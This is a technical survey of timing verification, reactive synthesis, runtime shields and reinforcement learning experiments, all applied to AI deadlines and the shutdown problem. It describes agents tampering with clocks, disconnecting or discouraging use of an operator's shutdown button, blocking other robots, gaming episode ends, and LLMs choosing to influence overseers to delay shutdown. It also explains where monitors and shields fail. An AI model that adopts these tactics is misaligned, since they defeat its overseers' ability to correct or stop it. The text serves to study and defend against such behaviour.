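A monitor could detect Set back by checking that the reading never decreases, but this check would not detect an agent that slows the clock. Suppose the agent has, in place of Set back, an action Skip that adds 1 to *now* and leaves *reading* unchanged. If the agent uses Skip after every Tick, the clock first reads 10 after 19 seconds. If it uses only Skip, the reading stays at 0 for ever. The reading never decreases in either case, so the monitor needs a second clock that the agent cannot affect.

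The checker found the exploit in this model only because the model included Set back. Designers usually model the actions they expect an agent to take, and few would think to list "edit the step count" or "suspend the program that updates the clock", although some language-model agents have altered real timers. Designers can be more cautious by letting the modelled agent write any value to every variable that the real agent has permission to change. The checker then finds tampering that the designer did not think of. This makes the model larger and produces many more violations, some of which the real agent would never cause.

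If the clock is kept on a separate machine, the designer can leave actions that stop or slow it out of the model. The proof then depends on the access controls between the two machines, which a timing model doesn't cover. "Verified to meet its deadline" means that the agent meets the deadline in every run of the model in which time keeps advancing. This result applies to the real agent only if the real clock stays within the error the model allows and the agent can't change the clock's reading in a way the model omits.

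## Verified controllers that meet a specification in unintended ways

Even if an agent cannot tamper with the clock, it can meet a time limit in a way its designer did not intend. A model checker tests whether every run of a model satisfies a formula. If the model contains no requests, the checker will approve an agent that cannot switch off, because the shutdown rule G(*request* → F≤3 *off*) is vacuously true when no request arrives.

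### Vacuous passes

Engineers who verify hardware ran into this problem in the 1990s. Beer and colleagues at IBM's Haifa research laboratory reported in 1997 that typically 20 percent of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the formula or the model of the environment.

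Beer and colleagues later defined vacuity by replacement. A formula is vacuous in one of its parts if replacing that part with any other formula never changes whether the model satisfies the whole. Trying every replacement is impossible, but for the shutdown rule one is enough. Replacing F≤3 *off* with "false" gives G(*request* → false), which means that no request ever arrives. This is the strongest formula any replacement can give, so a model that satisfies it satisfies all the others, and the original pass was vacuous. If the model violates it, the checker returns a run that contains a request, and the designer can see how the agent responds.

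A similar check replaces *request* with "true". The result, G F≤3 *off*, means the agent is never on for more than three positions in a row. An agent that never starts satisfies this formula, so it meets the original specification regardless of requests.

Not every vacuous pass matters. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which engineers did not regard every vacuity they found as a problem. Checking for vacuity under some definitions also takes a lot of computation, so a user may wait a long time for an unimportant warning.

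The fault also occurs in software that runs language-model agents. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) examines the checks that decide whether an agent has finished a task, and reports 47 that passed when the thing they were supposed to check was missing. An agent could therefore pass them by deleting its work. All 47 came from the authors' own catalogue of agent tasks, in code that had shipped and passed review. One check, meant to catch invented legal citations, built its search pattern from its own list of genuine references, so it never examined invented cases from a series of law reports that was not on the list.

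After repairing the checks, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested them on 209 deliberately damaged outputs, and the checks accepted none. But when they damaged the outputs in new ways, the same checks accepted 23.3 percent. They also describe checks that read a value supplied by the thing being checked. A time limit has this fault if the agent can edit the clock that measures it, and the remedy is to read a value the agent cannot control.

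### Winning by breaking the assumptions

In a vacuous pass, the condition of a rule happens to be false. A controller can also make it false. This is a particular danger in reactive synthesis. Few controllers can guarantee anything in every possible environment, so the designer states assumptions about the environment and asks the synthesis program for a controller that satisfies

assumptions → guarantees.

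A controller can also satisfy this implication by making the assumptions false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a football coach who promises to win a match if no player is injured, and who can keep the promise by injuring a player.

One of their formal examples translates easily to the reporting agent. Let *task* mean that the client sends a task, and *done* that the agent delivers it. The designer assumes that the client sends infinitely many tasks and waits for each delivery before sending the next task. The guarantee, written G(*task* → X *done*), is that the agent delivers every task at the next step.

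An agent that never delivers anything satisfies the implication, because it forces the client to break one of the assumptions. After the first task, the client can either wait for ever, which breaks the assumption of infinitely many tasks, or send another task without waiting, which breaks the other assumption.

A time limit helps here. Many synthesis tools accept only GR(1) formulas, a fragment of LTL for which synthesis is fast, and use a stricter form of the implication, in which a controller loses if it breaks a safety guarantee before the environment has broken a safety assumption. Delivery at the next step is a safety guarantee, and the idle agent breaks it while the client is still waiting, so the idle agent loses. If the guarantee is only that the agent eventually delivers each task, the idle agent wins again, because no finite delay breaks that guarantee.

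### A robot that blocks its neighbour

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, found that a standard tool regularly produces strategies of this kind. Their example is a maze with two rows of three cells. Walls separate the rows in the left and right columns, so a robot can change rows only in the middle column. The robot starts in the lower right corner and must keep returning to both the upper left and lower right corners forever.

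A second robot starts in the lower left corner. In each round, it moves at most one cell, and then the first robot does the same. Neither can enter an occupied cell. If the second robot could stay in the middle forever, the first could not do its task, so the designer assumes that the second robot keeps returning to the lower left and upper right corners.

A sensible strategy is for the robots to take turns. The first robot waits until the second has gone up through the middle and reached the upper right corner. The first robot then goes up and turns left, and both return in a similar way.

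The synthesis tool slugs produced a different strategy. Once the second robot has moved to the upper row, the first robot drives to the lower left corner and stays there forever. The second robot can never visit that corner again, so the assumption is false, which makes the specification true. If the second robot delays at the start, the first robot parks in the middle column and blocks the way. In both cases, the first robot never reaches the upper left corner.

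Majumdar and colleagues repair this by requiring the strategy to be non-conflicting, which means that after every finite part of a run, the environment must still be able to continue in a way that satisfies its assumptions. Parking for ever in the lower left corner violates this condition. Their algorithm finds a strategy that satisfies both this condition and the original implication, with the same asymptotic worst-case running time as the standard algorithm.

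They compared the two algorithms on larger mazes. They also tried a version in which the second robot could move two cells at a time and jump over the first, which made blocking impossible. The table gives the number of states in each strategy.

| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard algorithm | Non-conflicting algorithm | Standard algorithm, blocking impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 (blocks) | 46 | 35 |
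| 3 × 10 | 34 (blocks) | 1,401 | 1,119 |
| 3 × 20 | 64 (blocks) | 5,799 | 3,926 |
| 25 × 2 | 94 (blocks) | 2,144 | 744 |
| 63 × 2 | 397 (blocks) | 14,259 | 4,938 |

The standard algorithm returned a blocking strategy in every maze where one existed. These strategies are small because standing still requires little planning. They also took less than a second to compute for the largest maze, compared with 32 seconds for the non-conflicting strategy. A designer who chose controllers by size or computation time would wrongly pick the blocking strategy.

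The repair leaves the second robot some way to reach its corners, but perhaps not one that it can use, and this limit also matters for shutdown. Suppose the second robot has to return to the lower left corner to recharge before it can continue to the upper right. The non-conflicting strategy may block that detour, because it is based on the assumption that the second robot can go straight on.

### Four goals for a controller

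Bloem and colleagues argue that a good controller should meet four goals:

- *Be correct*: satisfy the guarantees whenever the environment satisfies the assumptions.
- *Don't be lazy*: satisfy the guarantees as well as possible even when the assumptions are false.
- *Never give up*: if no strategy can secure the guarantees in every environment, still satisfy them when the environment allows it.
- *Cooperate*: where possible, allow or help the environment to satisfy the assumptions.

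Standard synthesis meets only the goal of correctness, and none of the other approaches reviewed meets all four goals. Laziness is a serious risk for a shutdown rule. Suppose the designer assumes that the operator never sends two requests within 10 steps. If the operator presses the button twice within that time, the assumption is false for the whole run, and the agent may ignore every later request without violating the specification.

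Bloem and colleagues express several approaches as payoffs for the four possible outcomes. Only the order of the numbers within a column matters.

| Assumptions | Guarantees | Standard | Error-resilient | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| false | true | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| true | false | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| false | false | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The blocking robot is in the last row, which has the highest payoff in the standard column and the lowest in the cooperative column. But even the cooperative payoffs are wrong for shutdown. Suppose the assumption is that the operator can send a request, and the guarantee is that the agent delivers its report. An agent that blocks the operator and delivers the report gets 0.75, while one that leaves the operator in control but fails to deliver the report gets 0.25. A designer who cares more about shutdown than about the report has to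 swap these two payoffs.

### Preventing the shutdown request

The shutdown rule is an implication, and the agent may be able to influence whether its condition holds. Suppose the report takes 8 steps to write, the operator sends a shutdown request with probability 0.02 at each step, and any request ends the work. An agent that leaves the operator's shutdown button connected delivers the report with probability 0.98⁸, or about 0.85. If the agent can first spend one extra step disconnecting the button, a request can stop it only during that step, so it delivers the report with probability 0.98.

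Both agents satisfy the shutdown rule in every run, because they switch off if a request arrives. Both also have time to meet the deadline at position 10. Any method that maximizes the probability of satisfying both the deadline and shutdown rules will therefore produce an agent that disconnects the button.

The labelling function can remove part of the problem by making *request* true when the operator presses the button, rather than when the agent's computer receives the message. An agent that has disconnected the button then violates the rule if it keeps running after the press. But the agent may still be able to keep the operator from pressing the button, for example by reporting that everything is going well.

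### Why no LTL formula keeps the request possible

The designer wants a request to remain possible at all times. Computation tree logic (CTL) can express this because its formulas describe the tree of all possible continuations rather than a single trace. The quantifier A means "on every path", and E means "on some path". The formula AG EF *request* means that from every state the system can reach, some continuation leads to a request.

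No LTL formula has this meaning. Gordon gives a short proof in his Cambridge lecture slides, which uses two small models. Applied to shutdown, they are:

- In the *connected* model, the system starts in a state without a request. At each step, it either stays there or moves to a state with a request, where it then remains.
- In the *disconnected* model, the system stays in the state without a request for ever.

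A model satisfies an LTL formula if all its paths do. The disconnected model has only one path, which is also a path of the connected model, since the operator there might never send a request. Every LTL formula true of the connected model is therefore also true of the disconnected model. But AG EF *request* is true of the connected model and false of the disconnected model, so no LTL formula is equivalent to it.

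The argument applies to every requirement on single traces, with or without time limits. An agent cannot violate such a requirement by making some traces impossible. Majumdar and colleagues' condition has the same AG EF form, and they point out that no change to the GR(1) specification can replace it. An LTL formula such as F *request* can require a request to occur, but the agent then has a reason to provoke one.

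Synthesis offers a way round this limit. *CTL\* Synthesis via LTL Synthesis* (Bloem, Schewe and Khalimov, 2017) translates formulas of CTL\*, a logic that includes both CTL and LTL, into LTL by giving the controller extra outputs. One output signals that a reset state is still reachable, and others give the next input on a path to it. The LTL formula then requires that the reset occurs if the actual inputs match the ones given. The controller must satisfy this for every sequence of inputs, including the matching one, so the signal has to be true. The method relies on the synthesis procedure being free to design the controller, so it doesn't help someone who has to check a finished agent without such outputs.

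The designer also has to choose the right proposition. In the semantics that Bloem, Schewe and Khalimov use, the environment can choose any input at any step, so if *request* is an input, "some path begins with a request" is true of every controller. A checker would confirm that a request always remains possible, but only because the model gives the agent no way to prevent one. A more useful proposition is *received*, which is true when a request reaches the mechanism that switches the agent off.

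AG EF *received* also needs a time limit. An agent can satisfy it while blocking the operator for a year at a time, as long as each year of blocking is followed by a single step in which it accepts requests. AG EF≤5 *received* requires that from every state, a request can get through within 5 steps.

### Comparison with the shutdown problem

AI safety researchers and philosophers have stated similar conditions in words, in work on the shutdown problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes two well-known versions. Soares and colleagues (2015) asked for agents that tolerate or assist attempts to switch them off, do not deceive or manipulate their programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures such as shutdown buttons, and preserve the programmers' control as the system evolves. Thornley (2024) asked for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button,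 does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

The table compares Thornley's condition on interference with the two formulas.

| What the agent does | G(*request* → F≤3 *off*) | AG EF *request* | Neither prevent nor cause the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores a request | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
| Disconnects the button for good | satisfied | violated | violated |
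| Lowers the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.001 | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| Presses the button itself, then switches off | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| Leaves the button broken after an accident | satisfied | violated | satisfied |

AG EF *request* is weaker than Thornley's condition in one way, because it requires only that a press remain possible, however unlikely. In Thornley's model, an agent that tries to prevent a press lowers the chance of one from g to f, and the formula forbids the attempt only if f is 0. The formula is stronger in another way, because it requires the agent to repair a button that broke by accident, as Soares and colleagues wanted.

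Thornley also proves that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably choose to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press to what it expects with one. The reporting agent that disconnects the button does this. One assumption is that the agent is indifferent to tampering with the button in itself. A branching-time constraint rules out some tampering regardless of what the agent would gain from it, while training an agent to be neutral about shutdown aims to change its preferences.

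Thorstad doubts that an agent should never cause a shutdown request. If the agent's own actions would lead to a catastrophe, it may be right to encourage the operator to switch it off. A formula that allows this would need a proposition for "catastrophe ahead", which is much harder to label than a button press.

### A forklift in the corner of a room

Assumptions can also fail without any action by the controller. In *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) built a small robot and synthesized its controller from a specification. The robot had to deliver cargo between stations, avoid obstacles and stop when someone pressed an emergency button. It had two distance sensors, a station sensor and three motors.

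Maoz and Ringert's early specification for a robot forklift assumed that whenever the forklift turned, its distance sensor would be clear at the next step. Synthesis succeeded, and they found nothing wrong when they inspected the controller. But the real forklift turned in a corner of the room and stopped. It faced another wall after the 90-degree turn, so the assumption was false and the controller no longer had to do anything useful. They then weakened the assumption so that the sensor only had to be clear *eventually* after a turn. With this change, the forklift turned once and waited for the obstacle to go away.

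The controller also broke assumptions by its own actions. Another early specification assumed that the forklift would eventually leave the station if it drove forward. Sometimes the forklift drove forward, was still at the station one step later, and then stopped for ever, which made the assumption false. Maoz and Ringert found the cause by having their tool label each of the controller's transitions with the reason for including it. This was practical for a controller with 80 states, but the final controllers had 3,412 and 2,888 states, too many to inspect by hand.

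Sensor errors had more serious effects. The specification assumed that the forklift would meet at most two low obstacles between stations. When an unsteady distance sensor reported more, this violated the assumption, and the forklift kept driving forward without stopping for obstacles. A false station reading left it in an endless loop of stopping.

The length of a step mattered too. In one variant, the controller waited 2 seconds after each command, long enough for the motors to finish. When Maoz and Ringert ran the same controller without the wait, the forklift ran over cargo it should already have lifted, and it started to lower cargo at a station but finished only after leaving. For continuous operation, where a cycle took about 50 milliseconds, they added a signal to the controller that showed when the lift had finished. A rule such as "within 3 steps" would have meant 6 seconds in the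 first variant and about 0.15 seconds in continuous operation.

A case study of one robot and tests on five similar mazes can't show how often such failures occur, but they do show that the failures occur with standard tools and careful designers. They also show that a controller can fail this way without any wish to escape control, since synthesis returns a strategy that satisfies the formula. The forklift's designers discovered the mistaken assumption about turning only when they ran the robot in a real room.

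### Shields that override unsafe actions

If a designer can't inspect or fully verify a controller, a shield can enforce the specification while the controller runs. A shield is a separate program that corrects or prevents unsafe actions. Bloem, Jensen and colleagues (2020), in *It's Time to Play Safe*, constructed shields for specifications with real-time limits, using timed automata. Their shields come in two forms:

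- A *post-shield* sits after the controller and checks each output. It passes safe outputs on unchanged and replaces unsafe ones.
- A *pre-shield* sits before the controller and provides a list of safe actions, which can include waiting. When the time limit arrives, waiting disappears from the list, and the controller must act at once.

A program constructs a post-shield by solving a timed game in which the shield must avoid every violation, whatever the controller and the environment do. The solution identifies the states from which the shield can still keep the system safe. If the agent must be off within 3 seconds of a request, the shield does nothing for 3 seconds, because the agent may still comply, and then switches the agent off if it is still running.

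After correcting an error, the shield should hand control back, but it can observe only the controller's outputs, not its internal state. Bloem, Jensen and colleagues therefore give the shield a set of possible faults, including a clock that resets at the wrong time, fails to reset or swaps its value with another clock. The shield hands back control once every fault that could still explain the outputs implies the same current state for the controller. The guarantee covers only a single fault, not a controller that keeps resetting its clock. Recovery may also be impossible, for example if a fault changes a clock that the system never resets, because the shield and the controller can then never resynchronise.

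Post-shields were tested on a simulated line of cars. A reinforcement learning agent controlled all the cars behind the leader. It earned more reward for shorter gaps but was penalised for gaps of 5 metres or less. Each run lasted 2,000 time units or until a crash. The table shows the results of 1,000 runs for each setting.

| Cars | Crashes without a shield | Average reward, no shield | Average reward, shield added after training | Average reward, shield during and after training |
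|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 703 | 747 | 915 | 603 |
| 4 | 13 | 1,070 | 685 | 393 |
| 6 | 0 | 638 | 617 | 375 |
| 8 | 85 | 477 | 495 | 386 |
| 10 | 983 | 170 | 608 | 342 |

No shielded run ended in a crash. During training, agents without a shield earned considerably more, because they took risks that rarely led to a crash. The leader chose its acceleration at random, so it seldom reached full speed and then braked to a standstill, but the shield guards against even this case. For every number of cars, agents that received a shield only after training earned more than those that trained with one. Bloem, Jensen and colleagues say this effect needs more experiments.

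A shield, like a synthesized controller, depends on the accuracy of its model of the world. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that existing methods typically assume designers know all the transition dynamics relevant to safety, which they seldom do. Its shields instead allow for a range of transition probabilities, estimated from samples, and guarantee safety with high confidence. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that shields are still uncommon in reinforcement learning research, and connects a shield-synthesis tool to a widely used programming interface for training environments.

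A shield for the shutdown rule would not stop the reporting agent from disconnecting the operator's button, because the timed post-shields are guaranteed to leave safe behaviour alone and a run without requests never violates the rule. A designer who foresees this can add a proposition for the disconnection and forbid it with G ¬*disconnect*, a safety rule that a shield can enforce. But the designer has to list every such action in advance, including ways of discouraging the operator from pressing the button.

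## Reinforcement learning experiments on episode limits and shutdown

Some researchers have tried to train agents that have no reason to interfere with their own shutdown, instead of listing forbidden actions for a shield to block. What these agents learn depends partly on how the learning algorithm treats the end of an episode.

### Terminations and truncations

A termination is an ending that belongs to the task, such as when a walking robot falls over and can earn no more reward. A truncation is a cut-off by the training program when the robot could have kept walking. For example, the program might stop every run after 200 steps so that it can start again from a different position.

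Each Q-learning update includes the discounted value of the next state (bootstrapping), except after a termination. An algorithm that treats truncations as terminations gets the values wrong. Suppose an agent earns 1 for every step it stays upright, every step looks the same to it, γ is 0.99, and a timer cuts each run off after 200 steps. If the agent should stay upright forever, the correct value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If only the 200 steps matter, the correct value falls from about 87 at the start to 1 at the last step. The algorithm learns neither, because one update in 200 omits the next state's value. Its estimate settles at about 67, the solution of v = 1 + 0.99 · (199/200) · v.

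In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) recommend different fixes depending on why the time limit exists. If the limit is part of the task, the agent should observe how much time remains, which they call time-awareness. If the limit is only a convenience for training, the algorithm should still add the discounted value of the last state when the timer cuts a run off, which they call partial-episode bootstrapping.

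A small grid shows the difference. One corner is worth 50 and the opposite corner 20, each move costs 1, staying put is free, and the episode ends after 3 steps. Pardo and colleagues trained three Q-learning agents there:

- The standard agent always heads for the nearest goal, even when it can't arrive in time.
- The time-aware agent heads for the nearest goal if it can reach it, and otherwise stays put.
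- The agent with partial-episode bootstrapping heads for the goal worth 50, which is the right policy if there is no real limit.

They then tested both repairs on simulated robots with PPO, a widely used algorithm for training neural networks by trial and error. Across 19 control tasks, letting the agent observe the remaining time often improved performance and stability. The gain was clearest without discounting, where standard PPO often diverged. With partial-episode bootstrapping, a one-legged robot trained on runs of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

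### Behaviour near the last step

Time-awareness makes the estimates accurate, but it also lets the agent exploit the deadline. Pardo and colleagues' simplest example has two states. The agent can wait in A for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1, but it cannot leave B and receives −1 at every later step. Jumping with m steps left afterwards returns 1 − m, so the best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump. The time-aware agent can learn this policy, whereas an agent that cannot tell the time does best by never jumping.

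In another task, a car waits in a slow queue, nine slots from its exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward with probability 0.5. Overtaking does so with probability 0.8 but causes a crash with probability 0.1. Overtaking is better when the car has one slot to go and one step left, but when there is plenty of time, it only adds risk because the queue is almost certain to get the car to its exit. The time-aware agent learned to adjust its risk-taking to the time left.

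When the one-legged robot's episodes lasted 300 steps and it could observe the time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". It would have fallen if the simulation had continued, but only after the last step that counted, so this is horizon gaming without any mistake in the training.

Partial-episode bootstrapping removes the incentive to fall, because the algorithm values the last state by the future reward the robot could still get from it. A designer could use it even for an agent that really will stop at step 20. The agent would then try to finish in a state from which it could continue successfully. That state might still be harmful to others, because its value covers only the agent's own future reward.

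### Ending the episode on purpose

Agents can also exploit the episode limit by changing when the episode ends. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1, a goal 50 steps away gives a reward of 20, and the agent can end the episode at any time for a penalty of 10, say by driving into a wall. Without discounting, going to the goal returns 20 − 50 = −30, while crashing at once returns −10, so crashing is better. The same is true whenever the goal is more than 30 steps away. If a timer also ends the episode, the agent does better to wait than to crash when fewer than 10 steps remain, because the remaining step penalties add up to less than 10.

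The designer probably added the step cost to make the agent hurry. Making the goal worth more than 40 would fix this case, as would replacing the step cost with discounting. With γ = 0.99, the goal is worth about 12 from 50 steps away, and the crash is still worth −10. If the agent ends the run with a reset command instead of a crash, partial-episode bootstrapping also works, because the reset is then worth −10 plus the −30 still ahead.

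Two well-known cases come from video games. In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy wrote a program that watched a person play a game, inferred which numbers in the game's memory should go up, and searched for button presses that raised them. In Tetris it stacked the pieces badly, then paused the game indefinitely just before losing. In 2017 Saunders and colleagues described an agent that learned to get itself killed in the Atari game Road Runner, which kept it on the first level, where points were easier to earn than on the second.

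Murphy's program delayed an ending indefinitely, while the Road Runner agent caused one. Neither broke a rule of its game. In both cases the score depended on when play stopped, which the player could influence.

### Algorithms that ignore interruptions

A shutdown command also ends an episode, so the same arithmetic applies. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike and colleagues consider a shutdown that gives a return of 0. The agent has an incentive to avoid shutdown if it expects a positive return from continuing, an incentive to seek shutdown if it expects a negative return, and neither incentive if it expects a return of exactly 0.

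Orseau and Armstrong asked in 2016 which algorithms learn as if interruptions did not happen. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates their definition of safe interruptibility. An interruption replaces the agent's action with one from a separate interruption policy. The probability of this replacement rises towards 1 during training, so the agent can still explore early on but later obeys interruptions reliably. Learning is safely interruptible if, in the limit, it produces a policy that would be optimal without interruptions.

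Q-learning passes this test if it explores enough, but Sarsa, a similar algorithm, does not. Suppose the reporting agent can use live client data, which makes the report worth 10, or old data, which makes it worth 6. When the agent opens the live data, the operator makes it close the file half the time, and the report is then worth 0. Sarsa learns from the action actually taken next, so it values opening the live data at 5, the average of 10 and 0. It therefore learns to use old data, which avoids the operator's intervention. Q-learning learns from the best available next action, even if the operator forces a different one, so it values opening the live data at 10 and keeps doing so.

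Policy gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, also fail the test. Leike and colleagues note that a simple modification can sometimes make both these methods and Sarsa safe. They add that the result for Q-learning applies only if the interruption overrides the agent's action rather than holding the agent in place.

Leike and colleagues built a small grid in which an interruption may stop the agent on its way to a goal, and a button disables the interruption. They tested Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, and A2C, a policy gradient method. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) reports that Rainbow allowed shutdown, while A2C learned to resist it. Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts this result, although the two algorithms differ in other ways too.

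Thornley and colleagues say this approach does not work with policy gradient methods. They also say it ensures only that training never rewards the agent for avoiding shutdown, so the agent may still avoid shutdown in situations that training did not cover.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Krakovna and Kramár, argues that, under certain assumptions, a trained agent is likely to avoid shutdown in new situations. Suppose a reward function fits the training data and makes shutdown the best choice in some new situation. If its reward for shutdown is swapped with its reward for a state that the agent could keep revisiting, and the discount factor is high enough, shutdown is no longer the best choice. With nine such states, each reward function that favours shutdown has nine counterparts that don't, so if all are equally likely, the agent has at most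 a one in ten chance of shutting down. Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely. An agent that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one, and an agent may likewise generalise from familiar shutdown requests to new ones.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Another proposal is a shutdown timer, a utility function that makes the agent prefer to shut down after a set time. Thornley and colleagues think this would help but doubt that any duration is both long enough for the agent to be useful and short enough to be safe.

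*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents that have no preference about how long they run. Indifference is too fragile for this, because if an agent is exactly indifferent between a short run with 3 coins and a long run with 5, adding a sixth coin to the long run gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. Thornley instead uses a condition called POST, "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, however many coins either contains.

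Here, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. This seems to imply that the agent would resist shutdown at random. Thornley answers that a deployed agent is never certain how long it will run, so each of its options is a lottery (a probability distribution over trajectories) that gives some probability to every trajectory length.

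The argument then has three steps:

1. Given some conditions that competent agents should meet, POST extends to lotteries. The agent has preferences only between lotteries that give positive probability to the same lengths.
2. An agent that doesn't care which of several outcomes it gets won't pay to make one of them likelier. Someone who likes all the flavours on an ice cream shop's prize wheel equally won't bribe the owner to bias the wheel. Together with the first step, this implies Neutrality. If two options allow the same lengths, and one is at least as good for every length and better for some length, the agent always chooses that one.
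3. Resisting shutdown uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goals. If it is therefore no better for any length and worse for some length, a neutral agent never resists.

Thornley illustrates this with an agent that wants only paperclips.

| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
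|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options within each of the two middle columns and allows shutdown because that is better in both. Thornley's argument is attractive as a safeguard mainly because it does not require the agent to have good goals.

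The third step has exceptions, some of which Thornley describes. An agent might build a factory on top of its off switch simply because the site is convenient. It might also commit in advance to resisting shutdown. Suppose that half the time the agent gets bad news, makes 2 paperclips and shuts down late. Otherwise it gets good news, and makes 5 paperclips if shutdown is late but only 2 if it is early. After good news, the probability of early shutdown is 0.8. Before the news arrives, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown only after good news, which reduces this probability to 0.2.

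If shutdown is early, the agent has 2 paperclips with or without the robot. If shutdown is late, the expected number is 2.5 without the robot and 3.3 with it, because the robot makes more of the late shutdowns follow good news. A neutral agent therefore builds the robot if doing so uses no resources. Thornley expects such commitments to use resources and often to be impossible, but that depends on what the agent can build.

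### The DReST reward

Thornley and colleagues train for POST with a reward called DReST, for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories". The agent plays the same grid many times in a row. It collects coins, and can press a button that delays the end of the run. In run i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is how many earlier runs in the series had the length the agent has now chosen, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the short run four times out of four has its reward multiplied by 0.81 if it chooses the short run again, and by 1.23 if it switches.

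The agent cannot tell which run it is in, so it cannot alternate between lengths. In a series of two runs, an agent that always chooses the same length and collects every available coin earns 1 + 0.949 = 1.949. An agent that chooses each length with probability 0.5 earns 1 + (0.949 + 1.054)/2, or about 2.001, on average. Thornley and colleagues prove that, for any series of more than one run, every optimal policy chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible for the length chosen. They use policy gradient methods because standard Q-learning cannot learn to choose at random. DReST therefore suits algorithms that fail Orseau and Armstrong's test.

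Neutrality and usefulness scores measure how well the training works. The neutrality score is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l). With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. The usefulness score is the average fraction of coins the agent collects, out of those available in a run of the length it chose.

In Thornley and colleagues' main grid, a run lasts 4 steps, or 8 if the agent presses the button. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks with PPO and A2C on many grids and tested them on new ones.

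| Test | Reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grid, table of action probabilities | ordinary | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| One grid, table of action probabilities | DReST | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| New grids, PPO | ordinary | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| New grids, PPO | DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| New grids, A2C | ordinary | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| New grids, A2C | DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Ordinary agents did better in the training grids, but DReST agents scored higher on usefulness in new grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice prevents overfitting, as some other sources of randomness in training do.

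The divisor m is a practical weakness because a designer rarely knows the best possible result for each length. Thornley and colleagues tested leaving m out, with one coin worth 1 and the other worth between 0.01 and 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. An agent that chooses one length 89 percent of the time still scores 0.5, so this is a loose standard for neutrality.

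### From certain choices to uncertain ones

In these grids, pressing the button always delays the end of the run, whereas Thornley's theorem concerns uncertain choices, where an agent gives something up to change the odds of shutdown. Cullen and colleagues tested the move from certain to uncertain choices with language models. They fine-tuned a small Llama model with DReST on multiple-choice versions of the grids, then gave it the option of influencing a human overseer to make a longer run more likely. It did so 47 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for a model fine-tuned with an ordinary reward.

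An updated version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes a larger test with 500 questions. In one question, the model is drafting a mayor's speech. If it does nothing, the chance of early shutdown is 60 percent, and the speech will score 4 if shutdown is early and 9 if it is late. If the model interferes, the chance of early shutdown falls to 30 percent, but the scores fall to 3 and 8. Interfering raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, so an agent that maximises its expected score interferes and a neutral one does not.

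| Model | Mean probability of interfering, before and after DReST | Questions where interfering was the likeliest answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 → 0.30 | 59% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42 → 0.23 | 53% → 0% |

The training questions had only certain outcomes, so this is evidence that the effect carries over to uncertain ones. The result is weaker than the theorem, under which the probability of interfering should be 0. A system that always gives its most likely answer would almost never interfere, but one that samples its answers, with a 0.3 probability of interfering each time, would have a 0.97 probability of interfering at least once in ten independent opportunities.

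On control questions, the Llama model was reluctant to change the odds of shutdown even when doing so had no downside or improved the score for both lengths, which showed that it had learned something broader than neutrality. The Qwen model behaved more as the theory predicts. The larger test compared the trained models only with the originals, not with models fine-tuned on the same questions with an ordinary reward, so part of the drop may come from fine-tuning in general.

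### The cost to performance

Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents worse at their tasks. Suppose a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 99. An ordinary agent learns to press the delay button every time and collects 99. A perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 50. Both get the maximum usefulness score, because the measure compares each run only with the best run of the same length. If only one of ten possible lengths offered many coins, the neutral agent would miss about nine tenths of them.

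Thorstad compares the agent to someone who decides not to pay their taxes because they will have more money that way whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely.

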